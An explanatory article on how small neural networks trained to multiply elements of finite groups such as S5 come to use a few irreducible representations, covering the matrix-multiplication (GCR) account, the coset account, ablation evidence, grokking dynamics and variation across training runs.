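# Which Group Representations Neural Networks Learn When Trained to Multiply in Finite Groups

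## What is the task, and what does it mean for a network to use a representation?

Group multiplication is a small test task for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to recover a trained neural network's algorithm from its weights. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third. The network receives two elements, a and b, and has to output their product ab. Mathematicians understand finite groups thoroughly, so researchers can write down many of the structures a network might use and look for them in the weights.

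Researchers disagree about how networks solve this task. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks turn group elements into matrices and multiply the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and concluded that it tracks which cosets (certain subsets of the group) each element belongs to. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, then described structure that both accounts had missed. All three teams agree that the weights of a trained network use only a few of the group's irreducible representations.

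### Groups, subgroups and cosets

Adding hours on a twelve-hour clock is a group operation, in which 7 + 8 = 3 because the count starts again after 12. Addition modulo n works the same way for any n and gives the cyclic group Cₙ. Every group meets three conditions. Bracketing makes no difference, so (xy)z = x(yz). An identity element, e, leaves every element unchanged, as adding 0 hours does on the clock. Every element x has an inverse, x⁻¹, which combines with it to give e, as 5 does with 7 on the clock.

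Clock addition gives the same answer in either order, so the group is abelian, or commutative. With permutations, the order usually matters. For example, if σ swaps objects 2 and 3 and τ swaps objects 1 and 2, then στ, which means "first τ, then σ", sends 1 to 3, but τσ sends 1 to 2. All the permutations of n objects form the symmetric group Sₙ. The main test case in this literature is S₅, which has 120 elements, so its multiplication table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries.

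A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group, so it contains e and all products and inverses of its members. The 24 permutations in S5 that leave object 5 in place form a subgroup, written H₅. Multiplying every member of a subgroup H by a fixed element g gives the left coset gH if g is on the left, or the right coset Hg if g is on the right. The left coset gH₅ contains every permutation that sends object 5 to the same place as g does. The right coset H₅g contains every permutation that sends to place 5 the same object that g sends there. There are five left cosets of H₅ and five right cosets, each containing 24 permutations, and each set of five divides up the group without overlap.

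Two subgroups H and K are conjugate if K = gHg⁻¹ for some group element g, where gHg⁻¹ is the set of all elements ghg⁻¹ with h in H. If g sends 5 to 2, then gH₅g⁻¹ is H₂, the set of permutations that fix object 2. The five subgroups H₁ to H₅ are all conjugate. They have the same structure but different members. Every left coset of a subgroup is also a right coset of one of its conjugates. For example, the permutations that send 1 to 5 form both a left coset of H₁ and a right coset of H₅.

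A subgroup is normal if it equals all of its conjugates, in which case its left and right cosets coincide. S5 has 156 subgroups, but the only normal ones are S5 itself, the identity alone, and the alternating group A5, which consists of the 60 even permutations, those that an even number of swaps can produce. Different sequences of swaps can produce the same permutation, but their lengths are always all even or all odd. The two cosets of A5 are the even permutations and the odd ones, and they combine as even and odd numbers do under addition, so the product of an even and an odd permutation is always odd. If a subgroup is not normal, the left cosets of a and b do not always determine the left coset of ab.

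An automorphism of a group is a relabelling of its elements that preserves the multiplication table. On the clock, multiplying every hour by 5 is an automorphism. For example, it turns 7 + 8 = 3 into 11 + 4 = 3, which is also true.

### Representations and characters

Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" for the pattern of activity that stands for an input inside a network. In mathematics, a representation ρ of a group assigns an invertible square matrix ρ(g) to each element g, so that multiplying matrices matches multiplying group elements, with ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The dimension d is the number of rows in each matrix.

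The clock has a representation by rotations of the plane. Hour x corresponds to a turn through θ = 30° × x, and its matrix has the rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). Turning through 210° for hour 7 and then 240° for hour 8 makes 450°, which is the same as 90°, the rotation for hour 3. Faster rotations also give representations. At frequency k the angle is 30° × k × x, so frequency 5 turns the plane through 150° per hour. At frequency 4, however, hours 0, 3, 6 and 9 all have the same matrix, so the representation is not faithful. A faithful representation gives every element a different matrix.

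The character χ(g) is the trace of ρ(g), the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. For a rotation of the plane by θ, it is 2 cos θ, which reaches its maximum of 2 only when there is no rotation. Similarly, the character of any d-dimensional real representation of a finite group reaches its maximum of d only when ρ(g) is the identity matrix. Some power of g is the identity, so the same power of ρ(g) is the identity matrix, and the eigenvalues of ρ(g) must all have absolute value 1. The trace is the sum of these d eigenvalues, so it can equal d only if they are all 1, in which case ρ(g) is the identity matrix.

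Some representations are combinations of smaller ones. For example, each permutation in S5 has a 5 × 5 matrix that permutes five coordinates. These matrices form a representation, but they all leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. Removing that fixed direction leaves a representation of dimension 4, which cannot be split further because no smaller nonzero subspace is preserved by all of its matrices. A representation that cannot be split is called irreducible, or an irrep. The clock's rotation at frequency 1 is irreducible over the real numbers, because a turn of 30° preserves no line in the plane.

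Every finite group has finitely many irreps (S5 has seven), if representations that differ only by a change of coordinates count as the same.

| Irrep | Dimension d | d² | Matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 for every permutation |
| sign | 1 | 1 | +1 for even permutations, −1 for odd |
| standard | 4 | 16 | the 5 × 5 shuffling matrices without their fixed direction |
| standard-sign | 4 | 16 | standard multiplied by sign |
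| 5d-a | 5 | 25 | no equally short description |
| 5d-b | 5 | 25 | 5d-a multiplied by sign |
| 6d | 6 | 36 | no equally short description; multiplying by sign gives 6d again |

The squares of the dimensions sum to 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120, the number of elements in the group. The characters are often easy to compute. For the standard irrep, χ(g) is the number of objects that g leaves in place, minus one. It is 4 at the identity, 2 for a single swap and −1 for a permutation that moves everything. All the irreps of dimension 4 or more are faithful, but the sign irrep is not, since it depends only on whether a permutation is even or odd.

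The sum-of-squares rule generally requires complex numbers. Every irrep of S5 can be written with real matrices, so the rule also holds for S5 over the real numbers. It fails for C₁₂, which has two real irreps of dimension 1 and five of dimension 2, the rotations at frequencies 1 to 5, so the squares sum to 22 instead of 12. Each rotation's four matrix entries contain only two independent functions, a cosine and a sine, and counting independent functions instead of matrix entries gives 12.

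Automorphisms can exchange irreps. Multiplying every hour by 5 turns the rotations at frequency 1 into the rotations at frequency 5, so the two frequencies play the same role in the clock's multiplication table. In S5 every automorphism renames the five objects, which never turns one irrep into another. So the standard and standard-sign irreps play different roles in the multiplication table, even though they have the same dimension.

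### Splitting weights by irrep

Representation theory applies to a network's weights because many of them come in lists with one number per group element. Such a list is a function on the group, since it assigns a number to each element. Any function on a group splits into parts, one for each irrep, much as a sound splits into frequencies. For cyclic groups, these parts are the frequency components of ordinary Fourier analysis.

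A simple example in S5 is a function f that equals u on every even permutation and v on every odd one. It can be written as (u + v)/2 plus (u − v)/2 times the sign of the permutation. The first term, the average of f, is the part that belongs to the trivial irrep, and the second is the part that belongs to the sign irrep. The parts of f belonging to the other five irreps are zero.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, set out the general recipe. For a function f and an irrep ρ of dimension d, the coefficient is a d × d matrix,

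F(ρ) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g) ρ(g⁻¹),

where |G| is the number of elements and the sum runs over all of them. Adding up the parts recovers the function:

f(g) = Σ d · tr[F(ρ) ρ(g)],

where this sum runs over the irreps. A coefficient matrix has d² entries, so the part for ρ occupies d² of the dimensions available. In S5 that means 16 of 120 for the standard irrep and 36 for 6d. The parts are at right angles to one another, so the shares of a function's squared length that they account for always add to 100%.

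There is also a direct way to extract a part, without computing the coefficient matrix. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, use a classical formula for it:

P = (d/|G|) Σ χ(g) R(g),

where R(g) is the operation that shuffles the list of 120 numbers by multiplying every element's label by g on the left. (For complex irreps the formula takes the complex conjugate of χ.) Shuffling the list in all 120 ways, weighting each copy by the character and adding the copies leaves only the part that belongs to the chosen irrep. The formula needs nothing but the multiplication table, so anyone can compute the parts before training a network.

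A network uses an irrep when its weights, read as functions on the group, lie in that irrep's part. A single neuron has this property, which Wu and colleagues call irrep sparsity, when there is one irrep ρ and one fixed matrix A such that the neuron's weight for every element g is tr[ρ(g)A]. The irreps that appear this way across a trained network are its key representations. In random starting weights, each irrep's expected share is d²/120, which is about 13% for the standard irrep and under 1% for the sign irrep, so finding nearly all of a neuron's weights in one part is a strong regularity.

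For the standard irrep, irrep sparsity does not determine 16 numbers in the matrix A, nor does it specify how neurons with different matrices combine to produce an answer. A network could therefore use an irrep in this sense without multiplying two of the irrep's matrices. Chughtai and colleagues propose that the neurons combine to carry out matrix multiplication, while Stander and colleagues propose instead that they form coset circuits, which are sets of neurons that detect whether ab lies in a particular coset.

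### The network and its training

The inputs encode none of this structure. Each element enters as a one-hot vector, a list of 120 numbers with a 1 in that element's position and 0 everywhere else. No input shows a permutation as a rearrangement of objects, so the network can learn about an element only from the products in which it occurs. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which introduced S5 multiplication among a range of similar tasks, compared the problem to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku. Addition modulo 96 and multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo 97, for example, are the same task because their tables differ only in the names of the elements.

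In the standard experiment of Chughtai and colleagues, which Stander and colleagues reproduced, the first input passes through a left embedding and the second through a right embedding, which are separate because ab and ba generally differ. Each embedding is a table that assigns 256 numbers to every element. The network joins the two lists into one of 512 numbers and feeds it to a hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron applies a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A final table, the unembedding, converts the 128 outputs into 120 scores, or logits, one for each candidate answer c. The network's answer is the candidate with the highest logit.

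Nothing nonlinear happens between the embeddings and the hidden layer, and this permits a large simplification. Write x_a and x_b for the one-hot inputs, and E_l and E_r for the two embeddings. The hidden layer's weight matrix has 512 columns. The first 256 (call them W_l) touch only the left embedding, and the other 256 (W_r) touch only the right one. The inputs to the 128 ReLUs are therefore

W_l E_l x_a + W_r E_r x_b.

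The product W_l E_l is a single matrix with 128 rows and 120 columns, and multiplying it by a one-hot vector just picks out the column for a. Its i-th row is a list of 120 numbers, a function Lᵢ on the group. The right side gives a function Rᵢ in the same way. Neuron i computes

ReLU[Lᵢ(a) + Rᵢ(b)],

and the logit of candidate c is

Σ Uᵢ(c) · ReLU[Lᵢ(a) + Rᵢ(b)],

where the sum runs over the 128 neurons and Uᵢ(c) is the unembedding weight from neuron i to c. Three functions on the group, 360 numbers in total, describe everything that a neuron does. These are the functions that researchers split by irrep.

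Any algorithm the network learns must use the ReLUs to combine a and b, because the formula combines them nowhere else. Without the ReLUs, each logit would be one term that depends on a and c plus another that depends on b and c. The correct answer would then score no higher than a wrong one, on average over the whole multiplication table.

The researchers train on a random 40% of the table, 5,760 pairs, and test on the other 8,640. They use AdamW, a common form of gradient descent, for 250,000 steps, each computed on the whole training set. Weight decay is set to 1, so every step also shrinks the weights slightly towards zero, which favours solutions with small weights. Power and colleagues had found that weight decay more than halved the number of examples their transformers needed on S5, compared with most of the other changes they tried. They also found that when around 25–30% of the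 table was used for training, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to reach 99% accuracy on unseen pairs by 40–50%.

Grokking is a sharp rise in a network's accuracy on unseen examples long after it has memorised its training examples. Power and colleagues coined the term after training a network on division modulo 97. The network reached near-perfect accuracy on its training examples within a thousand steps, but took close to a million to reach it on unseen examples.

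Networks trained on S5 grok consistently, but the time they take varies widely. In Jeong and colleagues' version of the experiment, all 20 networks had memorised the training set by step 390. The median network reached 95% accuracy on the test pairs only at step 64,050, and individual networks took from 27,600 to 160,500 steps. Stander and colleagues analysed only networks that had fully grokked. A network that has only memorised its examples may have no general method for multiplying, but one that answers 8,640 unseen pairs correctly must have learned something about the group.

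The training set-ups differ slightly between papers. Wu and colleagues used Adam, a relative of AdamW, with a much weaker weight decay of 0.0002 and only 25,000 steps, and added an adjustable constant to each logit. Their networks grokked about ten times faster, but Wu and colleagues noticed no significant difference in the end result. Chughtai and colleagues varied the hidden layer's width from 32 to 256 neurons. The smaller networks often failed to generalise, but width had no noticeable effect on which irreps the networks learned.

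### The universality hypothesis

Chughtai and colleagues chose this task to test the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, and a circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them. In group multiplication, Chughtai and colleagues treat the irreps as the features and the way the weights manipulate them as the circuits.

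"A Toy Model of Universality" distinguishes two versions of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they share only underlying principles, which each network implements somewhat arbitrarily. If every network trained on S5 used the same method, but some applied it to the standard irrep and others to the five-dimensional irrep 5d-a, weak universality would hold but strong universality would not.

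Much of the case for studying small networks depends on whether separate training runs produce the same solution. Reverse-engineering even one small network takes a lot of work, and part of the justification is that the findings should carry over to the larger models people use. If the solutions differ between runs, explaining one network does not explain the next, let alone a larger one. Chughtai and colleagues argue that researchers should then focus on automated tools that can examine the models of interest directly.

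S5 is a good test case because the list of possible features is short and complete. Researchers can train many networks that differ only in their random starting weights, or also in their training pairs, and record which of the six nontrivial irreps appear in each. This is enough to test the strong version. To test the weak version, researchers must also identify the algorithm correctly before they can show that all the networks share it.

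## How could a network compose elements by multiplying representation matrices?

Chughtai and colleagues named their proposed algorithm "group composition via representations", or GCR. A network using GCR turns the two inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the candidate whose matrix matches the product. GCR generalises a method that Nanda and colleagues had found in networks trained to add modulo 113, where the matrices are rotations.

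### The GCR algorithm

For an irrep ρ of dimension d, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Convert the inputs a and b to the d × d matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply the two matrices. Because ρ is a representation, the result is ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. Give each candidate c the score tr[ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)], which equals the character χ(abc⁻¹).

The correct answer always gets the highest score. If c = ab, then abc⁻¹ is the identity element e, whose matrix is the identity matrix, so the score is d. No candidate can score higher, because a character never exceeds d. The score equals d only when ρ(abc⁻¹) is the identity matrix. If ρ is faithful, e is the only element with that matrix, so only c = ab scores d.

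If ρ is not faithful, it gives some different elements the same matrix, so the correct answer ties with wrong ones for the top score. On the twelve-hour clock, the rotation at frequency 4 gives hours 0, 3, 6 and 9 the same matrix, so each correct answer ties with three wrong ones. With the sign irrep of S5, the correct answer ties with 59 wrong ones, since half of the 120 permutations have the same sign as ab.

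The clock's rotation at frequency 1 is faithful, and its score for answer c is 2 cos(30° × (a + b − c)). For 7 + 8, the correct answer, hour 3, scores 2. Hours 2 and 4 score 1.73, and hour 9, opposite hour 3 on the clock, scores −2.

Two of the three steps suit a neural network well. In the first step, the embeddings only have to serve as a look-up table that stores the entries of ρ(g) for each element g. For the standard irrep of S5, that means 16 numbers per element. In the third step, the trace is a weighted sum,

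tr[ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)] = Σ ρ(ab)ᵢⱼ ρ(c⁻¹)ⱼᵢ,

where the sum runs over all rows i and columns j. The entries of ρ(c⁻¹) do not depend on the inputs, so the unembedding can store them as fixed weights. The second step is harder, because it multiplies numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. Only the ReLUs combine the two inputs, so the ReLUs would have to do the multiplying.

### Why more than one irrep helps

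A single faithful irrep is enough to answer every question correctly, but the correct answer's logit may be only slightly higher than the next highest. In the clock example the gap is only 2 − 1.73 = 0.27. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. The network computes this probability from its logits, so a wider gap means a lower loss. Scaling up all the logits would widen the gap, but this takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises.

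Adding a second irrep widens the lead because every character peaks at the correct answer, while the wrong answers that score well differ from one irrep to another. At frequency 5, the clock's score is 2 cos(150° × (a + b − c)). For 7 + 8, hour 3 again scores 2, but hours 2 and 4 score −1.73. Adding the scores from the two frequencies doubles hour 3's score to 4 and gives hours 2 and 4 a total of 0 each. The best wrong answers are then hours 1 and 5, with 2 each, so the lead grows from 0.27 to 2.

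The same thing happens in S5 with the standard and sign irreps. The scores depend only on what kind of permutation abc⁻¹ is:

| abc⁻¹ | Candidates c | Standard | Sign | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| identity (correct answer) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| one swap | 10 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| cycle of three objects | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| two separate swaps | 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| cycle of four objects | 30 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
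| cycle of five objects | 24 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| cycle of three and a swap | 20 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With the standard irrep alone, the correct answer leads by 2, and the highest-scoring wrong candidates are the ten that differ from it by one swap. Adding the sign irrep lowers the scores of those ten and raises the lead to 3. Giving the sign irrep more weight would not raise the lead further, because the highest-scoring wrong candidates now differ from the correct answer by a three-object cycle. These cycles are even, so the sign irrep adds the same amount to those candidates' scores as to the correct answer's.

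If a network used every irrep and weighted each character by its dimension, the result would be perfect, because the sum Σ d · χ(g) over all seven irreps of S5 is 120 when g is the identity and 0 for every other permutation. For a single swap, the seven terms are 1, −1, 8, −8, 5, −5 and 0. For abelian groups, He and colleagues prove that random starting weights lead a network towards such a solution. The neurons spread evenly over the nontrivial irreps and, by a kind of majority vote, approximate a function that singles out the correct answer. The S5 networks of Chughtai and colleagues use fewer irreps, most often two.

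### The sign circuit

The sign irrep has dimension 1, so multiplying its matrices means multiplying +1s and −1s. This is the only case in which Chughtai and colleagues show how ReLUs carry out the second step of GCR. The circuit needs four neurons, which compute ReLU(s + t), ReLU(−s − t), ReLU(s − t) and ReLU(t − s), where s is the sign of a and t is the sign of b.

For any number x, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. The first two neurons therefore add up to |s + t|, and the other two add up to |s − t|. If s and t are equal, |s + t| is 2 and |s − t| is 0. If they differ, |s + t| is 0 and |s − t| is 2. In both cases,

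|s + t| − |s − t| = 2st.

The table gives all four combinations:

| s | t | ReLU(s + t) | ReLU(−s − t) | ReLU(s − t) | ReLU(t − s) | Plain sum | \|s + t\| − \|s − t\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The minus sign is essential. Chughtai and colleagues print a plain sum of the four neurons and equate it with a multiple of sign(a) · sign(b), but if the neurons are equally scaled, the plain sum is the same for all inputs. The mistake is only in the printed formula, because the output weights that they report supply the missing minus sign. The weights from the s + t and −s − t neurons to candidate c are proportional to sign(c⁻¹), while the weights from the s − t and t − s neurons are proportional to −sign(c⁻¹). The circuit's contribution to the logit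 of c is therefore proportional to

sign(c⁻¹) · (|s + t| − |s − t|) = 2 · sign(a) · sign(b) · sign(c⁻¹),

which is twice the sign character of abc⁻¹. The circuit raises the logits of the 60 candidates with the right sign and lowers the other 60.

Wu and colleagues write the minus signs explicitly and describe a version that needs only two neurons, using the identity 1 − |s − t| = st. A network that can add a constant to each candidate's logit can set that constant to sign(c) and leave out the s + t and −s − t neurons. The networks that Wu and colleagues trained have such constants, but the main network of Chughtai and colleagues does not.

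That network has seven sign neurons instead of four, two of each type except t − s, which has one. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the single t − s neuron belongs to two overlapping sets of four. Stander and colleagues, who reject GCR as an account of the other irreps, also found sign neurons in every network they trained. They point out that one such neuron carries little information. For example, ReLU(s − t) is positive only if a is even and b is odd. It is zero in the other three cases, although the product is even in two of them and odd in one.

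The circuit is exact only because s and t are always +1 or −1, and it does not multiply numbers in general. If s and t were both 0.5, |s + t| − |s − t| would be 1, but 2st would be 0.5. Success with the sign irrep therefore does not show that a similar circuit could multiply larger matrices, whose entries take more values.

### Evidence from a network trained on S5

Chughtai and colleagues examined one S5 network in detail. They argue that it follows GCR, based on its logits, weights and neurons and a series of ablations. In an ablation, researchers remove part of a network's computation and measure how much worse the network performs.

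GCR predicts that the logits are sums of characters, which researchers can check without examining the network's internals. There are 120 × 120 × 120 = 1,728,000 logits, one for each combination of two inputs and a candidate output. Chughtai and colleagues compared them with the values of χ(abc⁻¹) for each irrep. The correlation was 0.767 for the standard character, 0.509 for the sign character and zero for the others, so standard and sign are this network's key representations. Because these two characters are orthogonal, the squares of their correlations add up to the share of variance explained by a weighted sum of the two, which is 84.8%. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the logits with this weighted sum, the loss on unseen pairs fell by 70%.

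The same two irreps dominate the weights. The figures in this table are shares of variance:

| Weights | Standard | Sign | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| left embedding | 93.0% | 6.95% | 0.00% |
| right embedding | 93.0% | 6.95% | 0.00% |
| unembedding | 84.5% | 9.58% | 5.96% |

The embeddings have therefore shrunk from a possible 120 dimensions to 17, with 16 belonging to the standard irrep and one to the sign irrep. This fits the look-up table in the first step of GCR, but it does not show that the neurons then multiply the matrices.

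The 128 hidden neurons divide cleanly between the two irreps. There are 119 standard neurons, 7 sign neurons and 2 dead neurons, which output zero for every input. No neuron mixes the two irreps. To find out what the neurons compute, Chughtai and colleagues took each neuron's output for all 14,400 pairs of inputs and split it into a part that depends on ρ(a), a part that depends on ρ(b), a part that depends on ρ(ab) and a remainder:

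| Neurons | ρ(a) | ρ(b) | ρ(ab) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 sign neurons | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.00% |
| 119 standard neurons | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

The equal thirds for the sign neurons follow from the algebra. When s and t are +1 or −1,

ReLU(s + t) = ½(1 + s + t + st),

so apart from a constant, the output contains s, t and st in equal amounts. The other three types of sign neuron have the same terms with different plus and minus signs. When the unembedding combines the four types, the constants and the terms in s and t cancel, leaving only st.

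The standard neurons have no such formula, and the part that depends on ρ(ab) is much smaller, but it is still the part that the network needs. Before any ablation, the loss is 2.38 × 10⁻⁶, so the network assigns almost all the probability to the correct answer in nearly every case. Spreading the probability evenly over all 120 candidates would give a loss of about 4.79.

| Change to the hidden neurons' outputs | Loss |
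|---|---|
| none | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| remove the ρ(ab) part for the standard irrep | 7.55 |
| remove the ρ(ab) part for the sign irrep | 0.0009 |
| remove everything except the ρ(ab) parts | no increase |
| replace the outputs with exact entries of ρ(ab) | 7.00 × 10⁻⁷ |

Without the standard part, the network has a higher loss than it would if it gave every answer equal probability, because it often gives a wrong answer high probability. Without the sign part, it still gives the correct answer a high probability, but the loss is several hundred times higher than with both parts. GCR predicts this, since the standard irrep is faithful and so is enough on its own to identify every product, while the sign irrep only increases the correct answer's margin over wrong ones.

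The ablations show that the ρ(ab) part matters, but they don't show that matrix multiplication produced it. If the output weights lay entirely within the standard and sign irreps, as they nearly do here, only the ρ(ab) part of the neurons' outputs could raise the correct answer above the average candidate, because the contributions of all the other parts to the correct answer cancel out over the whole multiplication table. Such a network would fail without its standard ρ(ab) part, however it computed that part.

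Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the 4 × 4 matrices ρ(ab), with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸, by isolating the ρ(ab) part of the standard neurons' outputs and applying a change of coordinates. The isolated part already consisted of combinations of the 16 matrix entries, so the small error shows that the hidden layer contains all 16 entries, but not how the network computes them.

The evidence for the third step is more direct. In the same coordinates, the weights from the hidden layer to the logits form a sparse, regular pattern that matches the formula for the trace of a product of two 4 × 4 matrices. The loss fell by 12% when Chughtai and colleagues kept only the 17 dimensions of the unembedding that belong to the two irreps, and rose to 4.80, about the level of random guessing, when they kept only the remaining 5.96% of the unembedding.

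They also followed the circuit through training. "Restricted loss" keeps only the ρ(ab) parts of the hidden layer, so it tracks the general method. "Excluded loss" removes those parts and tests the network on its training pairs, so it tracks memorisation. For about the first 2,000 steps, the network memorised, and excluded loss fell. From about step 2,200 to step 87,000, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, even though the network's loss on unseen pairs hardly changed. Performance on unseen pairs improved suddenly only between steps 87,000 and 120,000, as the total size of the weights dropped sharply. The general method thus formed long before the network's accuracy on unseen pairs improved. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the delay to leftover memorisation, which interfered with the general method until weight decay removed it.

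### How could ReLUs multiply 4 × 4 matrices?

Written out in matrix entries, the score for the standard irrep is

χ(abc⁻¹) = Σ ρ(a)ᵢⱼ ρ(b)ⱼₖ ρ(c⁻¹)ₖᵢ,

where i, j and k each run from 1 to 4. This makes 64 terms, each of which requires the network to multiply a number that depends on a by a number that depends on b.

If neurons squared their inputs instead of applying a ReLU, this would be straightforward. Two squares give an exact product, since

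xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²],

so 128 neurons could compute all 64 terms. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, prove that networks with quadratic activations can compose the elements of any finite group exactly in this way. Their general construction is less economical and uses 12d³ neurons for an irrep of dimension d, or 768 for the standard irrep. The proof establishes that multiplying matrices in one hidden layer is possible, but for a different kind of neuron from the ones in the S5 networks.

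For ReLUs, Chughtai and colleagues offer a suggestion. They note that most entries of their representation matrices are −1, 0 or 1, and that for such numbers

xy = ReLU(|x + y| − 1) − ReLU(|x − y| − 1).

Each of the two terms takes two neurons, one that responds when the number inside the absolute value is above 1 and one that responds when it is below −1, so the formula needs four ReLUs. The formula is correct but does not fit the network they examined. Each ReLU needs a constant of −1 in its input, and the hidden layer has no bias term to supply it. The embeddings could supply it instead by contributing −½ for every element on each side. But a constant function belongs to the trivial irrep, and the standard and sign irreps account for 99.95% of the embeddings.

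The network also has too few neurons for this scheme. At four ReLUs per product, 64 products need 256 neurons, and the network has 119 standard neurons. Chughtai and colleagues expect networks to use a more efficient procedure, such as Strassen's algorithm, which multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 products instead of 64. That would still take 196 neurons. Strassen's algorithm also multiplies sums of entries, which need not be −1, 0 or 1, so the four-ReLU formula would no longer be exact. The network could still use a cleverer or more approximate scheme, but Chughtai and colleagues did not identify one in the weights. Stander and colleagues later looked for matrix multiplication in their own networks and found it only for the sign irrep.

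The logits also match GCR only partly. In four S5 networks that Chughtai and colleagues list, the characters of the key representations explain 85%, 60%, 59% and 39% of the variance in the logits. They would explain 100% if the networks carried out GCR exactly.

Chughtai and colleagues reply that the unexplained variance is a by-product of approximate multiplication. ReLUs can only approximate the product of two matrices, they say, and also produce large terms that depend on ρ(a) or ρ(b) alone. These terms are not orthogonal to the ρ(ab) terms in the hidden layer, so the unembedding cannot extract ρ(ab) without including some of them. They suspect that the characters explain more of the logits in cyclic groups (over 92% in every network of this type) because the terms separate more cleanly there.

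The losses support part of this reply. In the network where the characters explain only 39% of the logits, the loss on unseen pairs is 3.14 × 10⁻⁵. Keeping only the ρ(ab) parts of the hidden layer lowers it to 1.52 × 10⁻⁷, about 200 times less. The network therefore does not need the other terms to answer correctly, and they raise its loss. But the reply depends on the ReLUs approximating a matrix product, which is disputed. Wu and colleagues object that Chughtai and colleagues treated the ReLU computation as a black box. Each of the 119 standard neurons uses particular combinations of the 16 matrix entries, and Chughtai and colleagues did not work out how those combinations produce ρ(ab).

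## Which representations appear, and how much do they vary between runs?

The S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues examined in detail uses the standard and sign irreps. To see whether other networks use the same two, they trained 50 networks of the same design on S5, each with a different seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and other random draws in a run. They also trained 56 other networks, one for each combination of seven groups, two architectures and four seeds. They counted an irrep as one of a network's key representations if the correlation between its character and the logits was above 0.005. This threshold is so low that even an irrep that contributes very little can count.

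### Fifty networks trained on S5

The sign and standard irreps appeared most often. Standard-sign, 5d-a and 5d-b appeared less often, at about equal rates, and 6d did not appear in any of the 50 networks. Networks most often had two key representations, typically sign and standard, but some had more.

All 128 S5 networks that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two sign neurons and a few neurons whose weights were nearly constant on the cosets of H₁ to H₅, the subgroups that each fix one object. Such weights are a constant plus a component in the standard irrep, so all 128 networks contained that irrep.

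Networks usually learn the sign irrep first. In the main network of Chughtai and colleagues, it appeared in the logits at about step 250, and the standard irrep at about step 50,000. Networks with small hidden layers learned the sign irrep early even if they never generalised. Some small networks that did generalise dropped it late in training, which made room for a larger irrep. Learning another irrep can also cause a second round of grokking. One network learned the standard irrep and improved suddenly on unseen pairs, levelled off while it learned 5d-b at around step 100,000, and then improved suddenly again.

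Networks often learned more complex irreps than Chughtai and colleagues had predicted. They measured complexity by the number of dimensions an irrep's part occupies, which is d² for a d-dimensional irrep of S5. The smallest faithful irreps of S5 are standard and standard-sign, with 16 dimensions each, so the researchers expected networks to learn nothing larger and to choose arbitrarily between these two or use both. Instead, networks commonly learned 5d-a or 5d-b, which occupy 25 dimensions each, and learned standard more often than standard-sign.

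The preference for standard is puzzling because standard-sign separates right answers from wrong ones better. With the standard irrep alone, the correct answer leads by 2 over the highest-scoring wrong answers, which differ from it by one swap. Multiplying by the sign makes those wrong answers' scores negative. The highest wrong score is then 1, so the lead grows to 3. Chughtai and colleagues also note that standard-sign performs better for the same total size of weights.

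The sign irrep, which networks learn early, reduces this advantage. When a network also uses it, standard has a lead of 3 as well, while standard-sign gains nothing. The two irreps might then be about equally useful, but standard would not be better.

Dimension still seems to matter somewhat, since the smallest nontrivial irrep is among the most common and the largest never appears. Chughtai and colleagues describe this as a probabilistic trend and suggest a better measure of complexity may exist.

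### Seven groups and two architectures

The seven groups are the cyclic groups C₁₁₃ and C₁₁₈, the dihedral groups D₅₉ and D₆₁, and the permutation groups S5, S6 (the 720 permutations of six objects) and A5 (the 60 even permutations in S5). Dₙ consists of the rotations and reflections of a regular n-sided polygon.

For each group, Chughtai and colleagues trained four simple networks with the same design as the main S5 network, and four one-layer transformers. Each transformer receives a, b and an equals sign as a sequence and gives its answer at the equals sign. Its attention layer moves information between the positions, and a hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons then processes it.

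| Group | Nontrivial irreps available | Key representations, simple networks | Key representations, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁₁₃ | 56 | 10–15 | 3–4 |
| C₁₁₈ | 59 | 11–12 | 3–5 |
| D₅₉ | 30 | 9–12 | 3–5 |
| D₆₁ | 31 | 11–15 | 3–9 |
| S5 | 6 | 2–4 | 2 |
| S6 | 10 | 3–5 | 1–2 |
| A5 | 4 | 3–4 | 1–3 |

The transformers generally used fewer irreps, although they have more parameters. The D₆₁ transformer that used nine irreps is an outlier, and its loss on unseen pairs was thousands of times higher than that of the other three.

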